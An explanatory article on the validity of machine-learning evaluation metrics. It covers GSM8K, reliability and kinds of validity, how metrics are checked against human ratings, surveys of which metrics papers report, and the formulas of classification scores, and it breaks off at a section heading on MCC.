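# Validity of Evaluation Metrics in Machine Learning

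## What a metric measures and what makes it valid

An evaluation metric is a rule that turns a machine learning system's outputs into a number meant to measure their quality. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is the simplest. Other metrics count the words a machine translation shares with a human one, or use a grade assigned by a separate language model. Developers use these numbers to choose between versions of a system, and researchers use them to support claims of progress. They also have some legal weight, since the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by the risk they pose.

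A metric is valid to the extent that evidence supports interpreting its score as a measure of what it is meant to represent. Most validity theory comes from psychology and educational testing, where researchers have long had to use answers to test questions to infer things they cannot observe directly, such as language proficiency.

### From a quality to a claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, describes a chain from a phenomenon to a task, a metric and a claim. A benchmark combines a task, its dataset and one or more metrics to compare systems. The review's example is the benchmark GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021).

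GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to solve school word problems and answer in free text. The dataset holds about 8,500 human-written problems, 1,000 of them for testing, and each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces a typical one: Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, so how many does she sell altogether? The metric is exact match. In the version that *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) describes, a short program extracts the last number in the model's output and counts the answer as correct only if that number equals the stored one, here 72. The claim based on the score can be modest (the model solves most problems of this sort) or large (the model can reason).

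A model's score on GSM8K can misrepresent its mathematical reasoning for several reasons. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that under 2% of the problems contain errors serious enough to invalidate them. Exact match ignores the working, so a model can get credit for a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning, and it can lose credit for a correct answer if it adds a closing remark containing another number. Still, getting the right answer does seem to depend on the working. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model of 6 billion parameters to give the answer with no intermediate steps, its success rate fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Scores can also be inflated by contamination, where test questions or close variants of them appear in a model's training data. Bean and colleagues cite marked drops in performance on newly written problems of the same kind as a likely sign of contamination.

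Whether a metric is valid depends on the claim it is used to support. GSM8K has been judged a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but the case is less clear when people read the same score as a measure of "logical reasoning". *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) centres its account on this dependence. It separates a criterion, which one can observe directly (accuracy on the questions in a certain algebra textbook), from a construct, which one cannot (mathematical reasoning). A high score on olympiad problems is decent evidence that a system can handle the algebra textbook, but much weaker evidence of expert-level human reasoning, which also takes common sense and adaptability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) makes the practical point that users care little about any particular mathematics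 benchmark and a good deal about whether the system can do their taxes.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that a concept should be explicitly defined before it is measured. Machine-learning researchers tend to skip this step. For GSM8K, the definition would have to specify, for example, whether reading comprehension is part of mathematical reasoning or interferes with measuring it.

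### Families of metric

Metrics differ mainly in where the number comes from:

- Counts of correct answers compare each output with a stored label. Accuracy and exact match belong here, as does F1, which combines false alarms and misses in one figure.
- Overlap metrics count the words or character sequences that an output shares with a reference, meaning a human-written answer. BLEU, for translation, and ROUGE, for summaries, are the best known.
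- Distances between distributions compare a whole set of outputs with a set of real examples, as FID does for generated images.
- Learned metrics are models trained on past human ratings to predict the rating of a new output.
- LLM judges are general-purpose language models that a researcher prompts to grade or compare outputs.
- Executable tests run the output, usually a computer program, and record whether it does what it should.

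In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) note that overlap metrics depend heavily on the quality of the reference, but that anyone can trace which words changed the score. Metrics built on neural networks handle synonyms and paraphrases better, but may carry biases from their training data that are hard to find.

### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if it comes out the same when repeated, and valid if it is right. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes an experienced New York teacher whom a statistical model of "teacher effectiveness" scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching almost certainly did not change that much, so the measurement was unreliable.

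Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, carry the standard formal treatment over to text generation. An observed score X is the sum of a true score T and a random error E. Reliability is the share of the variance in X, across systems, that comes from T:

reliability = var(T) / var(X) = 1 − var(E) / var(X)

One way to estimate a metric's reliability is to score the same outputs twice and correlate the results. Exact match gives the same scores every time, but an LLM judge may not. The choice of test items also adds random error to every metric's scores. Xiao and colleagues found that METEOR, an overlap metric, had a reliability of 0.966 over 100 news articles. Even with reliability this high, a standard deviation of 0.38 between systems implies a typical error of 0.38 × √(1 − 0.966), or about 0.07, so a smaller gap between two systems is little evidence of a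 real difference.

Adding test items reduces random error but not systematic error, which pushes scores in the same direction each time. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a benchmark of airline-booking tasks on which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the time, an error that repeating the test would not remove.

Validity is harder to establish because there is no true score to look up. Researchers instead gather several kinds of evidence, whose names vary somewhat between disciplines.

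| Kind of validity | Definition | What one would ask of GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The test covers all the relevant parts of the quality. | Do school word problems cover enough of mathematical reasoning? |
| Criterion | The score agrees with an accepted outside standard. | Do teachers who read the working rank the models the same way? |
| Predictive | The score forecasts an outcome outside the test. | Do high scorers make fewer mistakes in people's accounts? |
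| Convergent | The score correlates with other measures of the same quality. | Do high scorers do well on other mathematics benchmarks? |
| Discriminant | The score correlates less with measures of different qualities. | Does the score separate mathematics from general knowledge? |

Discriminant validity gets the least attention, and benchmarks often do badly on it. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, kept the 48 that passed their quality checks, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more than either agrees with a knowledge benchmark, but often they did not. Scoring format (multiple choice, exact match or LLM judge) predicted the similarity of two benchmarks better than the concept they were supposed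 to share did, with regression weights of 0.275 and 0.138 respectively.

One of their cases is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one item, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that the question cannot be answered. A biased model may pick John, but so may one that reasons poorly, and BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues concede that they did not separate out general ability, which may raise a model's scores on everything and could partly explain the high correlations between "reasoning" and "knowledge". Their result for scoring format is harder to explain by general ability.

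Convergent evidence can mislead, since two measures may agree because they share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of models that predict reoffending and use arrests as a stand-in for crimes. These models tend to agree with one another, but all of them miss crimes that lead to no arrest.

### Metrics as surrogate endpoints

Arrests, when used to measure crime, are a proxy, a measure that is easier to collect than the outcome of interest and takes its place. Medicine calls such a measure a surrogate endpoint and has rules for its use. For example, a trial of an AIDS drug may measure viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, because waiting to see whether patients live longer or better takes years. Reiter argued in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018) that text metrics are also surrogates, since word overlap with a reference is of no interest in itself and is worth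 computing only if it predicts whether people find the text useful.

Validation studies test a surrogate by measuring it and the real outcome in the same cases and checking how closely the two correlate. Reiter took his thresholds for this correlation from a German institute that assesses medical treatments. A correlation of 0.85 or more counts as high, 0.70 to 0.85 as medium, and anything lower as too weak to rely on. The correlation must also hold in new settings, because a surrogate is needed only where the outcome isn't already known.

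A surrogate that seems sensible can still fail. Jacobs and Wallach discuss software that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future costs, on the assumption that patients who need more care cost more to treat. But cost also depends on access to care, and Black and white patients with similar needs had very different past costs. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

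Language researchers rarely have anything like survival data. They usually check a metric against human ratings, which serve as the gold standard. Reiter notes that even these ratings fall short of what medicine would demand, which is a measurement of the effect on real users.

### Measuring agreement with people

Meta-evaluation is the evaluation of metrics themselves. Researchers usually do it by comparing metric scores with human ratings, either at the item level or at the system level. Item-level comparisons use scores for single outputs, such as one translated passage (translation researchers say "segment level"). System-level comparisons use each system's average score over the test set.

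A metric can be poor at the item level and good at the system level, because random errors cancel in the average. If a metric typically misses the human rating of a passage by 20 points, and the misses are independent and random, its average over 500 passages will be off by about 20/√500, or 0.9 points. Averaging does not reduce a consistent bias in favour of one system.

There are several ways to put a number on the agreement, and they can disagree badly. Take four systems:

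| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 |
| B | 68 | 31 |
| C | 66 | 32 |
| D | 20 | 10 |

Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. The formula multiplies each system's distance from the human average (56) by its distance from the metric average (25.75), adds up the products, and divides the total by the square root of the two sums of squared distances multiplied together. This gives 752 / √(1736 × 332.75), or about 0.99, but system D alone accounts for 567 of the 752. Without D the correlation is −1, and the metric ranks the three good systems in reverse order.

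Rank correlations compare only the orderings, not the size of the gaps. Spearman's correlation, which applies Pearson's formula to ranks, is 0.2 for the four systems. Kendall's, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, is 0. Pairwise accuracy, which Kocmi and colleagues proposed as the main measure for evaluating translation metrics, is the share of pairs of systems that a metric puts in the same order as people do. Here the metric correctly orders only the three pairs that include D, so its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. A developer who used it to choose between A and B would pick the worse system.

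This happens with real data. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) re-examined the metrics from a 2019 translation competition. For 22 English–German systems, a metric named YiSi-2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with human scores, but without two outlying systems the correlation was −0.01. To find outliers, they measure how far each system's human score lies from the median score, in units of 1.483 times the median of those distances. They set aside any system more than 2.5 units away. In the example above, D is almost 16 units away and A only 1. But if a metric wrongly gives a terrible system a high score, dropping that system hides a real fault. Correlations over a handful of similar systems are also unstable, so a figure of −1 for three or four of them may be chance.

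A weakness of pairwise accuracy is that it counts a pair of nearly equal systems as much as a pair that are far apart. In the data of Kocmi and colleagues, the best metric agreed with human ratings on 83.4% of all 3,344 pairs, and on 96.5% of the 1,717 pairs where the human ratings showed a statistically significant difference. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) addressed this weakness by introducing soft pairwise accuracy, which compares the confidence that one system is better under the metric with the confidence under the human ratings, so a disagreement over a near-tie lowers the metric's accuracy only slightly.

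At the item level, a metric's correlation with human scores also depends on which scores are grouped together. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes two common choices, which are to pool every translation of every passage or to correlate within each passage and then average. A metric that only detects easy passages can do well on the pooled correlation but be useless for picking the better of two translations of the same passage.

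### Human ratings as a measurement

The human scores used as the truth in all of these figures are themselves measurements, and they vary because raters get tired, read instructions differently and have different tastes. This limits how well any metric can correlate with them. Xiao and colleagues explain that the correlation between two measures cannot, on average, exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.64, a flawless metric will correlate with them at about 0.8.

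Inter-annotator agreement, or how closely human raters agree on the same outputs, helps in judging how well a metric correlates with human ratings. A correlation of 0.5 between a metric and a rater is poor if two raters correlate at 0.9, but respectable if they also correlate at 0.5. A metric can correlate with a rater more strongly than another rater does. Two equally noisy raters with a reliability of 0.5 will correlate at 0.5, but a metric that captured the true score would correlate with either of them at √0.5, or about 0.7, because only the rater's scores would be noisy.

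For labels such as "correct" and "incorrect", raw agreement overstates how reliable the raters are, because some of it happens by chance. Suppose two people each approve 90 of 100 answers. They would agree on about 82 by chance. If they actually agree on 86, then Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or only 0.22. Cohen's kappa suits two fixed raters. Fleiss' kappa allows different raters for each item, as long as the number of raters stays the same, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing ratings and ordered scales. Caban proposes an alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 when a score decides whether a system is deployed. These cut-offs are conventions, and the higher one is his own suggestion.

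High agreement between raters shows only that they respond to the same thing, which may not be the quality they were asked to rate. Xiao and colleagues examined three experts' ratings of 1,700 machine-written summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The rank correlations between experts for coherence ranged from 0.69 to 0.81, which is good agreement. But each expert's own ratings for coherence and relevance were correlated almost as strongly, at 0.65 to 0.71, although the two are supposed to be different qualities. The experts may have been rating much the same impression twice. A metric trained on those ratings could also fail to separate the two qualities, and checking it against the same ratings would not reveal the problem.

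## Surveys of the metrics researchers report

Researchers don't have to validate a metric before publishing a score. Several groups have surveyed the literature to see which metrics researchers use and how they report them. These surveys help show where a faulty metric would do the most damage, but they can't establish that a metric is faulty, since a metric may be popular because it works.

### What Papers with Code recorded

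The broadest data come from Papers with Code, a website that gathered machine-learning results into leaderboards, or ranked tables, for each benchmark dataset. Software extracted some results from preprints, and contributors entered others by hand. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues, 2020) analysed 32,209 results from the site as of mid-2020. They covered 2,298 datasets and came from 3,867 papers that appeared between 2000 and 2020.

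The researchers first had to identify the metrics. Contributors had entered 812 different metric names, including 63 for F1 (such as "F-Measure" and "H-Mean"). Some contributors had entered the name of a dataset, such as "Daily mail", instead of a metric. Others had entered labels such as "Kitchen" or "Books", and the researchers had to check the source paper to learn what the number was. They reduced the list by hand to 187 metrics and grouped variants under a common parent. They could not match a third of the names (271, including "All" and "Test") to any metric.

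Accuracy was the most common metric, used on 38% of the datasets. Precision, the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct, was used on 16%, and F-measure, the family that includes F1, on 13%. Contributors recorded only one metric for 77.2% of the datasets, two for 14.4% and three for 6%, and they never recorded more than six. The share with only one metric falls to 70.4% if variants such as ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 are counted separately. Accuracy was the only metric on 83.1% of the datasets that used it and F-measure on 60.9%, while BLEU was the only metric in 80.2% of its uses.

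The well-regarded alternatives Matthews correlation coefficient, balanced accuracy and Cohen's kappa were not reported for any of the 2,298 datasets. The Matthews correlation coefficient takes account of right and wrong predictions for both classes, and some researchers consider it one of the most informative metrics when one class is much larger than the other.

The same group returned to the data in *A global analysis of metrics used for measuring performance in natural language processing* (Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues, 2022), concentrating on 491 language datasets. BLEU and ROUGE were the most used metrics designed for language. Several newer metrics that their inventors had shown to agree better with human judgments did not appear at all. One of these, BERTScore, which compares texts by the similarity of their words' meanings in context, dated only from 2019 and had had little time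 to spread, but the group found the same pattern of use in data up to mid-2021.

### From popularity to adequacy

Both papers conclude that the large majority of metrics in use may give an inadequate picture of performance. Blagec and colleagues counted how often researchers used each metric, but based this conclusion on earlier literature, which reports that accuracy and F1 can mislead when classes are very unequal and that BLEU often agrees poorly with human ratings. They did not test any metric's validity on the datasets they counted.

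This matters most for accuracy. If 95% of the examples belong to one class, a classifier that always picks that class gets 95%. With two equal classes, it gets only 50%. The criticism therefore applies only to leaderboards with unequal classes, and the survey did not include class sizes. Recomputing each leaderboard with the Matthews coefficient would show whether the order of the systems changed, but that requires knowing which class the errors fell in, which accuracy figures alone don't show. The zero for the Matthews coefficient should also be measured against fewer than 2,298 datasets, since many of those are not for classification.

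The argument about language metrics is stronger, because their frequency of use shows researchers relying on them outside the setting that produced the evidence for them. Blagec and colleagues found that BLEU and ROUGE, designed for translation and summarization, are used for many other tasks, including question answering. They cite a study that compared metrics on three question-answering datasets. It recommended METEOR over the other metrics tested and warned that metrics from translation and summarization do not necessarily work well for question answering.

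Blagec and colleagues also acknowledge that a paper may contain results that nobody entered on the site, so the leaderboards reflect the contributors' choices as well as the researchers'. Some results do seem to be missing. Translation error rate, which counts the edits needed to turn a machine translation into the reference, does not appear in the 2020 data, but Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, found translation papers from the same period that reported it alongside BLEU.

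Adding the missing scores could only increase the number of metrics recorded for a dataset, so 77.2% is best read as an upper bound on the share of datasets for which researchers report a single metric. It does not directly measure the share of papers that report a single metric, because each dataset counts once however many papers used it.

### Counts that do not match

The two studies use the same release of the data, dated 13 July 2020, but some of their counts differ by a factor of three. METEOR appears on 13 datasets in the first paper and 39 in the second. GLEU, a measure of fluency, appears 3 times in the first paper and on 9 of 491 datasets (1.8%) in the second.

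The ten most common language metrics in the second paper have counts of 300, 114, 48, 39, 36, 33, 24, 18, 15 and 12, which are all multiples of three. The chance of this happening with ten arbitrary whole numbers is about 1 in 59,000 (3 to the power of 10), so some step in the analysis almost certainly multiplied the counts.

The error does not affect the whole paper. A separate table of classification metrics lists accuracy on 871 datasets and precision on 374. Neither number is divisible by three, and both match the percentages in the first study. The counts for pairs of metrics also seem correct. BLEU and METEOR appear together on 12 datasets, and ROUGE and METEOR on 10. METEOR never appears alone and is usually reported with BLEU and ROUGE, so these counts fit a METEOR total of 13 much better than 39.

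Dividing by three does not resolve all the discrepancies. A third of ROUGE's 114 is 38, but the text of both papers counts only 24 occurrences of ROUGE, nine of them alone. BLEU's 80.2% cannot be a share of 100 datasets, or of 300, where 240 would be 80.0% and 241 would be 80.3%. It would fit 81 out of 101, for instance, but neither paper gives the underlying counts. F-measure rises from 13% of datasets in the first paper to 17.1% in the second, which tripling does not explain.

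One possible cause is the structure of the database. Blagec, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) explain in *A curated, ontology-based, large-scale knowledge graph of artificial intelligence tasks and benchmarks* that every benchmark has two parent categories, its own task and a general one named "Benchmarking". A query that followed every route through the categories could count the same dataset more than once. But it is not clear why two parents would produce a factor of exactly three, and the cause remains unknown. The group has published both the database, in OpenBioLink's repository *Intelligence Task Ontology and Knowledge Graph (ITO)*, and its query notebooks, so other researchers can redo the counts.

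Even the total number of results may depend on how they were counted. A later release of the database covers 7,649 papers and 3,633 datasets, both far more than in 2020, but only 26,495 results, down from 32,209. With nearly twice as many papers, the number of results should not have fallen unless the counting method changed. The method may have changed when the group completely rewrote its import scripts and made the data model somewhat more compact, as described in the final project report, netidee's *Call 15 Endbericht* (2022).

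| Figure | How far to trust it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 38% of datasets, precision on 16% | Safe as a description of the site | The two papers agree |
| One metric on 77.2% of datasets | Safe as a ceiling | Contributors may have left metrics out |
| METEOR on 13 datasets | Probably right | Fits the counts for pairs of metrics |
| BLEU alone in 80.2% of its uses | Roughly right at best | Neither paper gives the underlying numbers |
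| F-measure on 13% of datasets | Doubtful | The second paper has 17.1% |
| BLEU on 61.1% of language datasets | Not safe | Apparently tripled |
| 32,209 results | Safe only as a count of database entries | A larger release has fewer |

If BLEU's true count is 100, its share of the language datasets falls from 61.1% to 20.4%, assuming that the total of 491 is correct. Tripling every count does not change the order of the metrics, so BLEU is still first and ROUGE second. The argument that researchers relied heavily on a few old metrics therefore still holds, but it should not be based on the percentages in that table.

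### One name for several metrics

While sorting metric names, Blagec and colleagues found that researchers often use one name for several different calculations, which is a problem for anyone who compares published scores.

"AUC", for example, means the area under a curve, but two curves are common. One plots recall (the share of positive cases that a classifier finds) against the rate of false alarms, and the other plots precision against recall. A classifier that guesses at random scores about 0.5 on the first. On the second, it scores about the share of positive cases in the data, which is 0.05 if one case in 20 is positive. An unlabelled AUC of 0.5 could therefore come from a worthless classifier or quite a good one.

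ROUGE has even more variants. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared word pairs and ROUGE-L measures the longest shared sequence. Each can be reported as recall, precision or F1, which combines the two. Suppose a reference summary has 10 words, a system's summary has 20, and they share 8. ROUGE-1 recall is 8/10, or 0.80, precision is 8/20, or 0.40, and F1 is 0.53. A paper might report any of these as "ROUGE-1", and many entries on the site did not specify which ROUGE variant was used. Readers tend to assume recall, which would favor systems that write long summaries.

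A BLEU score is ambiguous because it depends on how researchers prepare the text, including what counts as a word and whether "The" matches "the". Marie and colleagues took one Japanese–English system's translations from a 2020 competition and scored the same translations under different preparations. The standard procedure gave 25.5 points. Putting everything in lower case gave 26.9, and splitting the text more aggressively into separate units, with standardized punctuation, gave 27.8. The 2.3-point spread is about twice the 1.1-point gap between the competition's two best systems.

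The SacreBLEU tool fixes these choices and prints a signature that records them, so scores with the same signature are comparable. Blagec and colleagues similarly recommend that authors name the exact variant of any metric they report, print its formula, and either use a reference implementation or release their own code.

### Translation papers, read one by one

Marie and colleagues avoided the gaps in leaderboard data by reading the papers themselves. They searched the main conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics from 2010 to 2020 for titles containing "MT" or "translation", and kept the 769 papers that compared the quality of at least two systems. For each paper, they recorded the automatic metrics, any human evaluation of whole translations, any statistical significance tests, and whether the authors had copied scores from earlier work.

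Almost all the papers (98.8%) used BLEU, and 74.3% relied on it alone, with no other metric or human evaluation. Later authors, including Blagec and colleagues, sometimes quote 82.1%, but that figure covers only 2019 and 2020. Together, the two figures imply a share of about 71% for 2010 to 2018, so reliance on BLEU alone was growing at the end of the decade.

Reliance on BLEU grew during the survey period, even as researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics as improvements on it. At the conferences surveyed, 89% of these metrics never appeared in a translation paper other than the one that introduced them. Only two, RIBES and chrF, appeared in more than two papers. Marie and colleagues suggest that authors stay with BLEU because earlier work used it and they feel they know what a one-point difference means. Reviewers reinforce the habit. One reviewer for a 2017 conference was suspicious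 of a paper because it reported METEOR scores but not BLEU.

Two cases from the 2020 competition show that a conclusion drawn from BLEU alone can be wrong. For Japanese–English, BLEU ranked the system NiuTrans first with 26.6 points, ahead of Tohoku-AIP-NTT with 25.5, but human raters placed Tohoku first. So did chrF, which counts shared character sequences, by 0.536 to 0.535. For Chinese–English, the system that chrF and the human raters put first was fourth by BLEU, although only 0.3 BLEU points separated the top four. Both cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

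Significance testing would not have corrected the Japanese–English result. NiuTrans's lead in BLEU was statistically significant, whereas the difference in chrF was not. A significance test only assesses whether a gap could be due to chance in which sentences were in the test set, so it cannot show whether the metric measures the right thing.

Significance tests still guard against a different mistake, which is treating a score gap that depends on a single sentence as evidence that one system is better. Marie and colleagues demonstrated this by replacing the last sentence of Tohoku's output with one token repeated 10,000 times. BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7, a drop that most readers would take as proof of a much worse system, but the test found no significant difference. Their test draws new sets of sentences at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and compares the two systems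 on each. The altered sentence is missing from about 37% of those draws, and on these the two systems tie exactly. Despite this benefit of testing, the share of papers that ran any significance test never exceeded 65% in a year. It peaked in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016.

Before 2015, authors rarely compared their results with scores copied from other papers, but nearly 40% of papers did so in 2019 and 2020. Because BLEU varies so much with text preparation, many of those comparisons may mean little. In the same two years, 38.5% of papers claimed that a method outperformed other systems even though the systems were not all built or tested on identical data. Even a small difference in data can change scores considerably. Marie and colleagues trained English–German systems that differed only in the longest sentence allowed in training. Cutting the limit from 120 units to 60 lowered BLEU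 from 30.9 to 26.6, so an author who compared a new method with a system trained under the lower limit could mistake the effect of the limit for an improvement from the method.

In 2019 and 2020, 38 of 218 papers (17.4%) relied on BLEU alone, ran no significance test, copied scores without using SacreBLEU, and compared systems that used different data. Their experiments don't support their conclusions, though some of those conclusions may still be correct.

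The survey by Marie and colleagues is better evidence about reporting than the leaderboards, because it draws on what authors printed, but it is much narrower. Its search by title missed some translation papers, and the result may not hold for other branches of machine learning. The two approaches roughly agree about BLEU, which is some reassurance. BLEU is the only metric reported in 74.3% of the translation papers and in about four-fifths of its uses on Papers with Code. However, the first figure is a share of papers and the second a share of datasets, and only Marie and colleagues checked for human evaluation.

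### Benchmarks for language models

Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks, the source of the chain from phenomenon to claim, covers more recent papers. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for the three machine-learning conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the three on language. A keyword search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. The language model GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers made the final selection and answered a set of questions about each benchmark.

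The automatic screening could have excluded relevant articles. Bean and colleagues checked it against human decisions on 50 articles and report an F1 of 84%. Because this step only excludes articles, the most important measure is recall, the share of relevant articles that it kept. F1 alone doesn't determine recall, since an F1 of 84% is compatible with any recall from 72% (if everything the model kept was relevant) to 100%.

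The reviewers recorded which metrics each benchmark used, and whether it used only that kind:

| Metric | Used at least in part | Used exclusively |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 81.3% | 40.7% |
| Soft match, with partial credit | 20.9% | 0.9% |
| LLM judge | 17.1% | 3.1% |
| Human ratings | 13.0% | 1.8% |

Exact match appears far more common in this survey than accuracy was on Papers with Code, but the two surveys classify metrics differently. One counts a multiple-choice score as accuracy and the other counts it as exact match, so comparing their figures can't show a trend. In both surveys, counting correct answers is the most common way to score a system. Because Desai and colleagues found an effect of scoring format, agreement between two of these benchmarks is weaker evidence that they measure the same concept.

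In at least part of the test, 46.4% of the benchmarks asked for free responses, so the use of exact match does not mean that the tasks are all multiple choice. At most 30.1% used an LLM judge or human ratings, a figure that assumes no benchmark used both. At least 16% therefore scored free responses in some other way, possibly by running code or by extracting a final answer and matching it. Bean and colleagues advise authors to validate any such extraction.

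Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results. More articles, 53.4%, addressed validity, but Bean and colleagues describe this figure in three different ways, as the share that presented evidence of construct validity, the share that justified their benchmark as a valid measure, and the share that discussed the subject. One of their examples is a benchmark whose authors suggested that its design captured users' intentions better, which is an argument rather than a measurement. Measurements were less common, with 35.2% of articles comparing the benchmark with others for similar phenomena, 32.4% with a human baseline, and 31.2% with a more realistic setting.

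The review also found that 78.2% of articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were of contested concepts such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 27.0% included items chosen because they were easy to obtain. The review gives the example of an exam that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

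These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement. Two people independently coded 46 of the articles, with an average Brennan–Prediger kappa of 0.524. This version of kappa assumes that a guessing coder would choose every option equally often, so 0.524 corresponds to agreement on 76% of articles for a question with two options and 64% for one with four. The average kappa is below the 0.67 that Caban proposes for exploratory work, though he proposed that threshold for a different coefficient. It also covers 30 questions of different kinds. Coders probably agree more often on whether a benchmark used exact match than on whether its authors gave evidence of validity, so the 81.3% is probably more reliable than the 53.4%.

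Unlike the earlier surveys, the review covers the metrics that benchmark creators chose. It counts each benchmark once, however widely researchers use it. It omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some influential ones.

### After Papers with Code

Researchers can no longer update the Vienna group's counts from the original source, Papers with Code, because Meta, which had acquired the site, shut it down in July 2025. According to Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026), the leaderboards are gone and the address now leads to a list of trending papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Codesota hopes to replace the site, so it has an interest in the story, but Coursera gives the same shutdown date and adds that the old data remain public.

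In May 2026 Niels Rogge, who works at Hugging Face, relaunched Papers with Code as a new site under almost the same name. A week later he added support for more than one metric per benchmark (*Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, 2026). A survey of the site during that first week would have found a single metric on every leaderboard, regardless of how many the papers reported. Rogge uses AI agents to read papers and build the leaderboards, and at the launch he was verifying the results himself. Future surveys based on the site would have to check whether the agents read metric names correctly, much as Blagec and colleagues had to sort out the contributors' labels.

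Metric names may also become less informative as benchmarks grow more complicated. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, November 2026) describes tasks that each contain a whole software project. A control program takes the model through tens or hundreds of steps, and grading may need a separate computing environment as well as an LLM judge. The success rate depends on all of these as well as on the model, so two laboratories could report the same metric on the same benchmark while using different control programs, environments and judges.

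## What mathematical analysis shows about classification scores

Classification scores such as accuracy and F1 are formulas, so anyone can work out without data which errors change a score, by how much, and what score a classifier would get by guessing. The answers help show whether a score is a good choice, whereas surveys can only show how often researchers report it.

### Scores from a single table

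A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, positive and negative. Comparing its predictions with the true labels gives four counts, which together form a confusion matrix. Suppose a clinic tries a test on 100 patients, 95 of whom have a disease:

| | Predicted positive | Predicted negative |
|---|---|---|
| Actually positive | 90 true positives (TP) | 5 false negatives (FN) |
| Actually negative | 4 false positives (FP) | 1 true negative (TN) |

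The common metrics combine these counts in different ways:

| Metric | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN) | 0.91 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.96 |
| Recall, or sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.95 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 0.20 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.95 |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 0.57 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) | 0.14 |

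F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. MCC is the Pearson correlation between the true and predicted labels, so it runs from −1 to 1, and random guessing gives 0 on average. In this example, MCC is (90 × 1 − 4 × 5) / √(94 × 95 × 5 × 6), or about 0.14.

The accuracy and F1 are high because most of the patients are sick, even though the test recognises only one of the five healthy patients. Declaring everyone sick would score higher on both metrics, with an accuracy of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.97. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.50, and its MCC would be undefined (0/0), which researchers usually set to 0.

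True negatives don't appear in the formula for F1, so the clinic could add a thousand correctly classified healthy patients and F1 would still be 0.95. F1 also depends on which class the researcher calls positive. If "healthy" becomes the positive class, the same predictions give 1 true positive, 4 false negatives and 5 false positives, and F1 drops to 2/11, or 0.18. Swapping the classes doesn't change accuracy, balanced accuracy or MCC.

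How evenly F1 balances precision and recall depends on the share of cases that are positive. *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025) derives formulas for the Kendall correlation between F1's ranking of classifiers and the rankings by precision and by recall. The formulas assume classifiers spread evenly over all combinations of recall and false positive rate (the share of actual negatives that a classifier calls positive). With equal classes, F1's ranking correlates at 0.69 with precision's and 0.81 with recall's. When 1% of cases are positive, the correlations are 0.99 and 0.51, so F1 ranks classifiers almost exactly as precision does. The two correlations are equal only when about 38% of cases are positive. Real classifiers are not spread so evenly, and many of those combinations are worse than guessing, so the exact figures would differ in practice.

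### The case for MCC, and the replies

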